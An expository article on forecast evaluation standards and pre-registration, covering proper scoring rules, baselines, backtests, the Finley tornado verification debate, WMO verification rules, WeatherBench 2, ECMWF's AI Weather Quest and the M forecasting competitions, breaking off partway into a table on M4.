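# Agreed evaluation standards and pre-registration for forecasting models

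## What is fixed before a forecast is scored, and why it matters

Forecast evaluation compares predictions with what later happened. Weather services do it daily, and economists, seismologists and epidemiologists have their own versions. In artificial intelligence, researchers test AI systems as forecasters, and people also forecast what AI systems will be able to do. In each case, somebody has to decide what counts as the outcome, how to measure a forecast's distance from it, which events to include, and what a forecaster must beat to count as good. Sensible people decide these things differently, and if they decide after the outcomes are known, their choices can determine which forecaster scores best.

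Evaluation standards and pre-registration guard against this. An evaluation standard is a shared set of rules for what to forecast, how to score the forecasts, what to compare them with and how to report them. Pre-registration means filing a dated plan or forecast in a public or sealed record before anyone involved has seen the outcomes or the test data.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote that meteorologists had been arguing over verification for more than half a century, largely because they could not agree on a scale for measuring how good a forecast is. He also saw that a bad scale leads forecasters to start "playing the system" by studying how each possible forecast would affect their score, because this is often easier than studying the weather.

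### Seven things to settle

An evaluator has to fix the quantity, the horizon, the data, the metric, the baseline, the treatment of missing forecasts and the report.

The first thing to fix is the quantity being forecast. A forecast of "rain tomorrow" can't be scored unless it specifies where, how much and by which gauge. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) requires an earthquake forecast to have a stated latitude, longitude, magnitude and time range, and a result that anyone can read off without further interpretation. Forecasting tournaments use the term "resolution" for deciding, under stated rules, how a question turned out.

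Small changes in the quantity being predicted can greatly change the result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of predicting how far a social media post will spread. A model can be right close to 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, because few posts ever do and "no" is nearly always correct. In the same dataset, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher under pressure to publish might try both versions and report only the first, as a success.

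The horizon is how far ahead a forecast reaches, measured from the forecast origin, which *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) defines as the last data point the forecaster has. Two forecasters with the same target date but different origins have different tasks because their horizons differ.

Evaluators also have to choose which record of events to treat as the truth. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) tested Italian forecasts on past earthquakes, found "many versions of the past", and ran the tests on two catalogues. One was a national catalogue covering 1981 to 2002. The other went back to 1901, drew partly on historical accounts and measured magnitude on a different scale, so the team had to convert its magnitudes with a regression equation.

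Some days are harder to forecast than others, so a forecaster who skips the hard ones will appear more accurate. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) points out that scores are directly comparable only if they cover exactly the same set of situations. An evaluator can require a forecast for every case, fill in missing forecasts with the baseline, or compare each pair of forecasters on the cases they share. Any of these may work, provided that forecasters know which one applies before they choose what to skip.

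A well-designed evaluation can still fail at the reporting stage. If the organisers may leave out a horizon, a region or an entrant after seeing the scores, they can choose which results to show despite the rules set earlier.

### Two scores for probabilities

The metric is the formula that turns forecasts and outcomes into a number. For yes-or-no events two formulas dominate. Let $p_i$ be the probability a forecaster gave to event $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score over $n$ events is the mean squared difference:

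$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

It runs from 0 for a perfect forecaster to 1 for one who is always certain and always wrong, and anyone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. (Brier's own formula added up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. Figures in that form are double today's.)

The logarithmic score, or log loss, looks only at the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

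$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome})$$

The logarithmic score has no upper limit. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that happens scores 4.6 on it, and one who gives it 0% scores infinity. Lower is better with both formulas, though some authors, including Gneiting and Raftery, reverse the sign so that higher is better.

What recommends these two formulas is that neither can be played in the way Brier complained of. A metric is a proper scoring rule if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if any other report does worse. For the Brier score a few lines of algebra show it. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability $q$ but states $p$. The event happens with probability $q$, at a cost of $(1-p)^2$, and otherwise the cost is $p^2$. The expected score is

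$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q - 2pq + p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on $p$. The first is zero when $p = q$ and positive otherwise, so a forecaster does best only by reporting the probability they actually believe.

Absolute error, $|p - y|$, encourages forecasters to exaggerate, though it looks reasonable. For a forecaster who believes the probability is $q$, its expected value is $q(1-p) + (1-q)p = q + p(1-2q)$. When $q$ is above one half, this falls as $p$ rises, so the forecaster does best by stating 100%. Someone who believes 70% therefore expects a better score from saying 100% than from saying 70%. The zero-one score checks only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) lists it as proper but not strictly proper. Forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs, but they get the same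 score for saying 51% as for saying 99%.

### Four events, two winners

A proper scoring rule discourages forecasters from misreporting their beliefs, but it doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing among proper rules after seeing the results. Suppose four events turn out yes, yes, yes and no. Forecaster A gave yes a 99% chance each time, forecaster B gave it 50%, and forecaster C gave it 75%. Lower scores are better on both the Brier score and log loss. A beats B on mean Brier score (0.245 to 0.250), but B beats A on mean log loss (0.69 to 1.16). C beats both on either metric, with scores of 0.188 and 0.56.

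| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (99% each time) | 0.245 | 1.16 | 0.255 |
| B (50% each time) | 0.250 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| Constant 75% | 0.1875 | 0.56 | 0.375 |

Someone who chooses the metric after seeing the results can choose the winner. A narrowly beats B on the Brier score, but B beats A by a wide margin on the logarithmic score, because A gave a 1% chance of failure to the one event that failed, which carries a penalty of 4.6. The constant 75% forecast beats both on either of these proper scores, but loses to A on absolute error, which is improper.

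A longer test would not fix this. If 750,000 of a million such events came out yes, the averages in the table would stay the same. As the algebra above shows, the Brier score penalizes each forecaster by the squared distance from the true frequency, and 99% is 0.24 away from 75% while 50% is 0.25 away. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) state in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities does best in the long run under any proper score, but that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Real forecasters are all imperfect, so the choice of metric has to depend on how the forecast will be used. The logarithmic score is the natural choice where one confident miss would be ruinous.

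The ranking of forecasters can depend even more on the choice of score when each forecast is a single number. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the values and predicted the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always predicted 5, and the "pessimist" always predicted 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. The pessimist had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97 for the statistician, and an absolute percentage error about one-eighteenth of the next lowest. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast instead of the outcome.

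The asset was nearly worthless on most days and spiked on a few, so its mean lay far above its median, and the statistician had reported the mean without knowing that the metric called for something else. Gneiting then added a fourth forecaster with the same knowledge who knew the metric in advance and gave the best number for it. That forecaster tied with the statistician on squared error and beat everybody on the other three. Hence Gneiting's demand: disclose the metric beforehand, or tell forecasters which feature of their distribution to report, such as the mean or the median. Disclosure alone does not make a metric sensible, though. Under absolute percentage error the winning forecast was 0.0000000001, every day. (Forecasts that take the form of a range need scores of their own, which epidemiologists use heavily.)

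### Baselines and the skill score

A Brier score of 0.245 means little by itself. In a desert, where it almost never rains, anybody can score close to zero by saying so. The usual remedy is a baseline, a simple reference forecast that a useful forecast must beat, and a skill score that expresses the improvement over it as a share of the improvement a perfect forecast would make:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{S_{\text{forecast}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}{S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

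A perfect Brier score is 0, so the skill formula for that metric simplifies to $1 - \text{Brier}_{\text{forecast}} / \text{Brier}_{\text{baseline}}$. A skill of 1 means the forecast was perfect, 0 means it did as well as the baseline, and a negative value means it did worse.

Brier's paper includes ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19 in the doubled form. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster's skill was about 55%. Brier added that nobody knows the 30% in advance. A forecaster without skill would have to use past climate records, and if the rate in those records had been 20%, the baseline would have scored 0.44.

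The choice matters far more with forecasters A and B. A's skill is about plus 2% against a baseline of 50%, but about minus 31% against a baseline of 75%. So a rule that defines the baseline as "the base rate" is incomplete unless it also specifies which years are used to calculate that rate.

For quantities that change over time, the simplest baseline is the naive forecast, which repeats the last known value. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* notes that on a random walk, a series whose steps are pure chance, the naive forecast is in theory the best, and any model that appears to beat it has been lucky. Stock prices and wind speeds are close to random walks. Researchers often skip the comparison with a naive forecast. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 141 papers that applied AI to earthquake forecasting and found that 66.9% compared their model with a baseline of any kind, usually another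 machine-learning model or an assumption of pure randomness. They cite a neural network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would strike. Two other researchers later matched its results with a two-parameter model.

Skill scores are generally improper, even when they are based on a proper score, as Gneiting and Raftery warn. They divide by the baseline's score, which also depends on the outcome. Suppose the baseline for a single event is 10% and a forecaster believes the probability is 30%. If the event does not happen, the baseline's Brier score is 0.01, and dividing by it multiplies the forecaster's own Brier score by 100. The forecaster therefore maximizes expected skill by stating about 0.5% instead of 30%. The gain from such hedging becomes slight as independent forecasts accumulate. With only a handful of events, it is safer to rank people on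 the raw score and quote the skill score only as a description.

### Tests on the future and tests on the past

In a prospective test, forecasters submit their forecasts before the events happen. Zhang and colleagues call this the gold standard, since nobody can tune a model to data that do not yet exist. The drawback is that the test can take years. The Italian earthquake experiment that Werner and colleagues describe was to run for five years in one version and ten in the other.

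A backtest uses past events, and the forecaster is meant to use only what was known before them. But the builders of the Italian models had typically tuned them on some or all of the earthquakes in the backtest, so a good result might show only that a model fits the data it was fitted to. Werner and colleagues put more weight on bad results, because a model that cannot account even for its own training data is a poor candidate for forecasting future earthquakes, and a backtest can rule it out with little effort.

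Seismologists use an intermediate form, the pseudo-prospective test, in which the evaluator replays old data as if they were new. The modeller fits the model on data up to some date, forecasts the next period, and compares the forecast with what happened. Usually the evaluator then moves the date forward and repeats the test, which time-series researchers call a rolling origin. This imposes real discipline, but it has two weaknesses. One is leakage, meaning that information about the outcome reaches a forecaster who is not supposed to have it. This can happen when somebody cleans or rescales the whole dataset before splitting it, or picks an input that indirectly encodes the answer. The other is the modeller's memory. In *Design and Implementation of a 25-Yr Pseudoprospective Earthquake Forecasting Experiment in China* (2025), Zhang and colleagues warn that people who know how the later data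 turned out may build that knowledge into a model without noticing, and no cut-off date in the software prevents this. They therefore treat such replays as preparation for a genuine prospective test, or as a complement to one.

### Pre-registration

A prospective test prevents the forecaster from seeing the outcomes before making a forecast, but the scorer can still see them before choosing how to score it.

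*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) is the classic account of how choosing an analysis after seeing the data can mislead researchers. Gelman and Loken think that few researchers run twenty analyses and report the best, but that many run one reasonable analysis when they would have run a different, equally reasonable one had the data looked different. Their invented example is a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a mathematics test when its questions concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect only among women, since women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher tests whichever pattern appears and sincerely reports having done a single test. The reported probability of a fluke is still wrong, because many other patterns would also have counted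 as support for the theory.

The evaluator of forecasters A and B is in the same position. They could fairly argue that the logarithmic score is too harsh on a single miss, or that a forecaster who gives 99% probabilities and misses one in four should not win anything. Which argument comes to mind may depend on which forecaster is ahead.

Pre-registration is the answer that Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, promote. They define it as committing to the steps of an analysis without advance knowledge of the outcomes, usually by posting the plan to an independent registry that dates and preserves it. Their argument leans on psychology as much as on statistics. People who have seen a result tend to believe that they would have predicted it, or even that they did, and good intentions are no protection against that. A dated document is. (They rated the case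 strong in theory and still short of experimental proof.)

Researchers can change a plan after registering it. Nosek and colleagues imagine a researcher who plans to test 100 infants but can recruit only 60, and some of them fall asleep, which she had not planned for. She records what she changed and why, so readers can judge whether the changes were self-serving. Similar problems arise in forecasting, such as when an agency stops publishing the statistic a question depends on. If an evaluator can foresee the problem, it is better to register a decision rule that names another source to use if the first disappears.

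The plan also constrains researchers only if they report their results against it. Nosek and colleagues cite a review of studies with registered plans in which 70% of the published papers left out at least one measured outcome. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* therefore includes reporting all the planned analyses in its definition of preregistration, along with writing the plan and posting it in time.

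### A forecast, a plan and a standard

People use "pre-registration" to mean registering either a prediction or an analysis plan, a distinction Ledgerwood (2018) draws in *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*. Registering a prediction shows that the data did not shape the theory, while registering an analysis plan shows that they did not shape the choice of test. Someone can do either alone, and registering a correct guess does not make a sloppy analysis sounder. Nosek's group answered in *Reply to Ledgerwood* that a prediction without an analysis plan is "inert", since nothing specifies how the data would count against it.

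*The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) is a good example of how to lodge forecasts before they are scored. The researchers set out to show that they could spot financial bubbles and forecast when they would end. They distrusted backtests, because researchers keep adjusting their methods and the event being predicted keeps changing. So they wrote each forecast in a file, kept the file secret to avoid moving the market, and published its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. They lodged three forecasts in November 2009 and a fourth in December, and promised to reveal all of them on a set date, whether right or wrong.

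The team said openly that it had left the definition of success for later. When it opened the files in May 2010, Brazil's stock index and gold had changed course inside the forecast windows, a corporate bond index had turned just before the forecast date, and cotton was still rising. These results could count as two successes out of four, three out of four, or two with one pending. The team judged them partly with a "bubble index" that it had developed more recently. Without a definition of success fixed in advance, nobody can say how well the forecasts did, even though the team can't be accused of altering them.

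A plan can also be registered without a forecast, as when a tournament organiser files the questions, the metric and the baseline but has no view on any outcome. A field can also share a standard without registering anything. Of the 63 forecasting papers that Gneiting counted in the 2008 volume of *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared error. This shared metric makes papers easier to compare, but each author could still choose the region, the season and the baseline after seeing the results.

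Participants in the Italian earthquake experiment agreed on the "Rules of the Game" and lodged their forecasts with a testing centre before the start on 1 August 2009. Under those rules, every forecast gave an expected number of earthquakes for each cell of a grid. The evaluators would assume that the actual numbers followed a Poisson distribution, which describes independent random events and has a variance equal to its mean. Werner and colleagues checked that assumption against a century of Italian records and found that over five-year periods the mean was 8.55 earthquakes and the variance was 23.73. Because earthquakes cluster, their numbers vary more than the agreed rule assumed, so forecasts would fail their tests more often than they should. The team found the flaw within a year of the start, through a trial run on old data, but eighteen forecasts had already been submitted.

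## Weather forecasts: shared verification from 1884 to AI weather models

By 1884, weather services already faced the problem of scoring forecasts. That spring, J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. He marked each district, usually twice a day, as favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes over the next eight hours. He counted a "favourable" forecast as correct if at least one funnel cloud appeared inside the district during that time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) presents the pooled results in a two-by-two table.

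| | Tornado seen | No tornado seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after he published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%.

### What Finley's critics proposed

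Gilbert's remedy was to leave out the 2,680 easy cases. There were 123 occasions on which Finley forecast a tornado, or one occurred, or both, and he had 28 hits, a ratio of 0.23. Gilbert then subtracted the hits that luck would have produced. Someone who scattered 100 tornado forecasts at random over 2,803 occasions, 51 of them with tornadoes, would expect $100 \times 51 / 2803 \approx 1.8$ hits. Taking these off both parts of the ratio gives

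$$\frac{28 - 1.8}{123 - 1.8} \approx 0.22$$

The philosopher C. S. Peirce reasoned differently. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some fraction of the predictions and a random guesser had made the rest, and asked what fraction would reproduce Finley's table. The answer is the share of tornadoes forecast minus the share of quiet occasions with a false alarm:

$$\frac{28}{51} - \frac{72}{2752} \approx 0.52$$

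The mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed another formula, which gave 0.14. Gilbert's and Peirce's measures both give zero, meaning no skill, to a person who always forecasts a tornado and to one who never does, but they give Finley widely different scores.

Peirce's and Gilbert's scores differ because they penalize false alarms differently. Suppose Finley had issued 200 more tornado forecasts, all wrong. Peirce's score would have fallen only from 0.52 to 0.45, because 200 is a small share of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. Gilbert's would have fallen from 0.22 to 0.07. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, says that Peirce's score generally approaches the plain hit rate when events are rare. It therefore suits users for whom false alarms do little harm, but gives too high a rating to a service that warns too often.

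Other critics questioned the data and the rules. Finley had conceded that his 800 or so reporting stations were too few to cover the districts, so some of his "false alarms" may have been correct forecasts of tornadoes that nobody reported. H. A. Hazen objected that a tornado just outside a district counted the same as no tornado. H. H. Clayton accepted that a verifier needs some latitude but wanted the amount stated in advance, to remove personal judgment. According to Murphy, Clayton also objected that Gilbert calculated the effect of luck from the tornado frequency in the test period instead of from earlier records. In 1950, Brier made the same point about rain forecasts.

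### The World Meteorological Organization's standard

The technical regulations of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather and climate, now include rules of the kind Clayton wanted. They apply to the large computer models behind most forecasts. The *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System* (WMO, 2023) lists what every participating centre must verify for a model that produces a single forecast. Outside the tropics, the list covers air pressure at sea level, wind at five levels of the atmosphere, and both temperature and the height of the pressure surfaces at three.

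Forecasts from different models come on different grids, and a coarse grid hides small errors. In 2011, WMO's Congress therefore approved a revision that put all comparisons on a grid of 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, finer than the earlier 2.5. The revision also fixed how centres convert their output to this grid, so that no centre could improve its score by smoothing its forecast during the conversion. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that runs one of the leading global models, summarised the changes (ECMWF, 2011).

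Two scores do most of the work. Let $f_i$ be the forecast at grid point $i$, $a_i$ the value that occurred, $c_i$ the normal value for the date and $w_i$ a weight for the area the point represents, with the weights summing to 1. The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical size of a miss. The anomaly correlation (ACC), here in its simplest form, measures whether the forecast put the unusual weather in the right places:

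$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i (f_i - a_i)^2}$$

$$\text{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)(a_i - c_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i (f_i - c_i)^2 \; \sum_i w_i (a_i - c_i)^2}}$$

The second formula depends on the normal values, which meteorologists call the climatology. If a centre uses old records that are too cold for today's Arctic, both the forecast and the outcome will look unusually warm there, and they will correlate for a reason unrelated to the forecast's skill. The 2011 revision therefore gave all centres one climatology, drawn from an ECMWF reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by feeding old observations through a single modern model.

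Forecast scores also depend partly on which record of the actual weather is used. One such record is an "analysis", a model's best estimate of the present state of the atmosphere. A centre that checks its forecasts against its own analysis has an unfair advantage, since both may share the same errors. WMO's procedures therefore also use observations from an agreed list of stations.

Each centre computes its own scores and sends them every month to ECMWF, which WMO designated as a Lead Centre. Centres must send all scores for all forecasts verified that month, so they cannot leave out a bad week. They must also report changes to their models and describe once a year how they apply the standard. ECMWF supplies the formulas, the climatology, the station lists and the file format, and publishes the comparisons.

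National services have practical reasons to accept this standard. Many of their forecasters work with output from other countries' models and need to know which to trust, and the centres that run the models want to see where a rival does better. One participant at a WMO meeting of verification experts said that running a model without verifying it conflicts with the principles of quality management. The scores in the manual are also meant to be as simple and easy to implement as possible. These are the organisations' own explanations, but they fit the limits of the agreement. According to recommendations on verifying local forecasts that ECMWF published in 2003, attempts to impose one strict set of scores had proved difficult and undesirable. Global models all forecast the same few quantities everywhere, whereas a local forecast may be about fog at one airport.

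### WeatherBench 2

Machine-learned weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They spread quickly in the 2020s, and many of their builders came from technology companies outside the WMO system. The baseline they chose could greatly affect how impressive a result looked. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reported a preliminary comparison over 13 Atlantic storms. Google DeepMind's five-day forecasts misplaced storms by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for the main US physics model. The comparison left out ECMWF's model, which had long been the leading one. DeepMind's model also did better than the official human forecasts, which is stronger evidence of its skill than having less than half the US model's error.

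WeatherBench 2, which Stephan Rasp and colleagues at Google and partner institutions released in 2023, gives AI models a common backtest. It borrows much from WMO, including the 1.5-degree grid. It treats ERA5, ECMWF's current reanalysis, as the truth. The main test year is 2020, which entrants must keep out of their training data. The headline variables include temperature, wind, humidity, pressure and rainfall. Single forecasts get an RMSE for most variables, while ensembles, which consist of many possible futures, get a score for the whole range they predict. The baselines range from climatology and the naive forecast to ECMWF's physics model. That model's forecasts are checked against ECMWF's own operational analysis, because measuring them against ERA5 would show an error even at the start of the forecast.

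WeatherBench 2 rankings have several limitations. As in any backtest, a team that tries fifty designs and publishes the best has partly fitted its model to the test year. Many AI models also start their forecasts from ERA5, which uses observations made some hours after the nominal start time, an advantage no live forecaster has. Reanalysis rainfall is a rough estimate rather than a measurement. The headline scores average over the whole globe and year, so they are a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare, violent weather.

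### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, which began scoring forecasts in August 2025, avoids the problem of a known test year by running in real time. Entrants forecast average temperature, average sea-level pressure and total rainfall for weeks that begin about 19 and 26 days ahead, a lead time at which even good models barely beat climatology. For each point on a 1.5-degree grid, they assign probabilities to five ranges, from the lowest fifth of past values for that time of year to the highest.

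ECMWF's *Submitting Forecasts* sets the timetable. Models may use only data up to midnight UTC on Thursday. Teams have until 23:59 UTC on Sunday to submit, and ECMWF publishes the scores on day 37. The extra days help teams with slow computers or late data, but the organisers must trust teams not to use weather observed after the Thursday cutoff. Knowing Sunday's weather would help little, though, in forecasting a week that starts 15 days later. Since a rule change for the second year, the forecasts become public once submissions close, so each one is on record about two weeks before the first day it covers.

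The metric is the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered outcomes. Let $Y_k$ be the probability that a forecaster gave to the lowest $k$ fifths combined, and let $O_k$ be 1 if the outcome fell within them and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\text{RPS} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} (Y_k - O_k)^2, \qquad \text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\sum \text{RPS}_{\text{forecast}}}{\sum \text{RPS}_{\text{climatology}}}$$

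The second formula is the skill score used to rank the entrants, and its sums run over all places and weeks. The baseline, climatology, assigns a 20% probability to each fifth. The score penalizes a near miss much less than a bad one. For example, ECMWF's instructions include a sample forecast that gives 85% to the second-highest fifth and 15% to the highest. For a single place and week, its skill is 0.96 if the second-highest fifth occurs, 0.40 if the highest does and −1.52 if the lowest does.

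ECMWF's *Evaluation System* specifies summing the scores for each 13-week period before dividing to get the skill score. Climatology scores 0.4 when the middle fifth occurs and 1.2 when either extreme fifth does. If ECMWF calculated skill for each place and week and then averaged the results, the same error would count three times as much in a week in the middle fifth as in an extreme one. Summing first also leaves forecasters little to gain from the kind of hedging that skill scores can reward.

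A team qualifies for a period's ranking in the contest only if it submits a forecast every week with the same model. However, the organisers let teams that miss a deadline for technical reasons send the forecast by email, according to ECMWF's *AI WQ Advisory Board mtg 6 Summary of results* (2026). Each team may enter three models and is ranked on its best, so a team with three entries has more chances to rank well by luck.

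ECMWF runs the contest, supplies the data that forecasts are scored against, and enters its own team. It publishes the scoring code and the forecasts, so anyone can recompute the table. Its team did not win either of the first two periods.

### Results of the Quest so far

In *The AI Weather Quest*, Talib, Loegel and colleagues (2026) reported on the first two periods, from September 2025 to February 2026. Five models beat climatology at both ranges in the first period, and seven did in the second. MicroDuet, from a team led by Microsoft, won both times. It uses machine learning to correct errors in ECMWF's physics forecasts, and it was significantly better than the physics model on all three variables at both ranges. The best model that used no physics forecasts was clearly better than the physics model only on rainfall.

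Talib and colleagues picked the top scorer of each type and tested it on the same weeks used to pick it, which favours the winners. The evidence for MicroDuet is stronger because it led in the autumn and again in the winter, on new data. MicroEnsemble's own account, *AI Weather Quest*, puts its skill at double that of ECMWF's corrected physics forecasts, but this is double a small lead over climatology. Judah Cohen, a member of the team, said "the accuracy is modest" in CBS News' *MIT researchers use AI to improve weather forecasts up to 6 weeks*.

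Other teams led in later periods. ECMWF's *Awards Webinars* lists a Chinese team, CMAandFDU, among the top scorers for March to May 2026, along with two teams that had not appeared in the earlier award events. In October, Envision (2026), a Chinese energy company, announced that its model had ranked first for days 19 to 25 in the latest edition. The announcement gives no result for days 26 to 32, which the contest also scores.

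Gains on the leaderboards don't necessarily mean that AI forecasts improved over the year. Talib and colleagues took the rise from five models to seven, together with better scores lower down the table, as a sign that teams were refining their systems. ECMWF's newsletter (2026) reported that the number of models above climatology kept growing. When a member of the contest's advisory board asked how much of this growth came from newcomers, ECMWF separately counted the models that had taken part in at least 80% of the weeks. The number of these with positive skill had stayed fairly stable, and most of the growth came from new entrants (ECMWF, *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results*, 2026). The same analysis found that skill was high during a spell of El Niño or La Niña conditions and during recent heatwaves, so a good season may reflect easier weather as well as better models.

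### Smooth forecasts

Critics often object that averaged error scores reward forecasts that are too smooth. Suppose a storm will drop 10 centimetres of rain on one of two neighbouring towns, and the forecaster cannot tell which. If the forecaster picks a town, the total squared error is 0 half the time and 200 the other half, because a wrong pick is off by 10 centimetres in both towns. The expected error is 100. A forecast of no rain anywhere also scores 100, and a forecast of 5 centimetres for each town scores 50 whichever town gets the rain.

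The smooth forecast scores better because predicting the mean minimises expected squared error, as with Gneiting's "statistician" and the volatile asset. But it describes weather that will not occur in either town, and if the authorities issue flood warnings at 8 centimetres, it will never trigger one. A neural network trained to minimise squared error learns to blur its forecasts in the same way, and it blurs them more at longer lead times because the weather is more uncertain.

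The objection is right about single forecasts judged on RMSE, which can reward smoothing. WMO's 2011 revision partly addresses this by adding scores for "forecast activity", which measure how strongly forecasts depart from climatology. A model with a low RMSE and much less activity than the real atmosphere has probably gained some of its accuracy by smoothing. Asking for probabilities is a better solution. A forecaster who gives each town a 50% chance of 10 centimetres expresses the same uncertainty without forecasting a drizzle that isn't expected, and a proper score rewards this. ECMWF's machine-learned ensemble, in regular operation since July 2025, produces a set of possible outcomes from which users can estimate such probabilities.

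Probabilities do not fully solve the problem of extremes, because ordinary days still dominate an average. The Quest's top category covers a fifth of all past weeks, including many that were not extreme.

### Scoring only the disasters

Scoring forecasters only on the disasters that occurred rewards those who always predict disaster. Finley would score 55% on his 51 tornado occasions, while a forecaster who predicted a tornado every time would score 100%.

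Proper scores offer no protection here. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ and states $p$, and the evaluator applies the Brier score only when the event happens. The forecaster then pays $(1-p)^2$ with probability $q$ and nothing otherwise, so the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2$$

This is smallest at $p = 1$, whatever the value of $q$, so someone who believes there is a 1% chance of a hurricane scores best by forecasting one with certainty. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma*.

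When people present results, they can easily make the mistake of judging forecasts only on events that happened. ECMWF's *DJF Awards presentation* (2026) includes maps of the chances of rain and snow that two models gave for the week of a January 2026 snowstorm, beside what happened. Such maps help explain a forecast, but a storm chosen because it struck cannot show how often either model gave high chances of storms that never came.

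One remedy is to choose which cases to score using information known beforehand. The Quest does this with tropical storms, a category it added to the ranked contest for forecasts from November 2026. It scores forecasts for each ocean basin only in the months when storms are usually active there, but it scores every week in those months, whether or not storms occur.

Another is to keep all the cases and give more weight to the dangerous part of the scale. For a quantity such as rainfall, let $F(z)$ be the probability the forecaster gave to an amount of $z$ or less, and let $y$ be the amount that fell. The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score is

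$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}$ equals 1 if the rainfall was $z$ or less and 0 otherwise. The squared term is the Brier score for the question "will it rain no more than $z$?", and the integral adds up these scores over every possible $z$. An evaluator who cares about floods can set the weight $w(z)$ to 1 above 50 millimetres and to 0 below. A forecaster who gave high odds of a flood on a dry day still pays for it, because the dry day stays in the test. The score remains proper because the weight depends on the threshold in the question and not on what the weather did.

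However, scores based on few events are uncertain whichever formula is used. Finley's three months contained 51 tornado occasions. Even if these were independent, his hit rate of 55% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the true uncertainty was larger because tornadoes come in outbreaks. For the rarest events, an evaluator may have to wait years to tell which of two good forecasters is better.

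## The M competitions: common data, simple baselines and hypotheses stated in advance

Unlike weather centres, which all forecast the same atmosphere, businesses and governments forecast thousands of unrelated quantities, such as a shop's sales or a country's exports. Researchers who invented methods for such time series long tested them on whatever data they had. In 1979 Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared a range of methods on one shared collection. They found that Naive 2, a naive forecast adjusted for the season, was on average 1.4% more accurate than ARIMA, the sophisticated family of models that most statisticians then preferred. Academic statisticians reacted badly to this finding, as Makridakis and Petropoulos recall in *The M4 competition* (2020).

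Makridakis and Hibon had run every method themselves, so poor results could be blamed on the analysts rather than the methods. In the first M competition, named after Makridakis, invited experts made the forecasts. Armstrong and Lusk (1983) report in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)* that the 1982 results compared 21 methods, generally on 1,001 series. The organisers withheld the end of each series until they had collected the forecasts, then scored the forecasts against it. The M3 competition used the same procedure on 3,003 series in 2000.

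Hyndman (2017), in *M4 Forecasting Competition*, wrote that a new method had little chance of publication in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, which Hyndman edited, unless it was competitive with the original M3 entries. But the M3 answers had been public since 2000, so any later test against them was a backtest. In an editorial titled *The M4 competition*, Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020) conceded that methods now tended to overfit the M3 data, and that some researchers chose settings to suit the known answers.

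### The rules of M4

M4 ran from 1 January to 31 May 2018, and the organisers released the withheld values on 4 July, according to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition*. M4 used 100,000 real series from business, finance, economics, demography and other fields.

| Frequency | Series | Values to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 23,000 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 8 |
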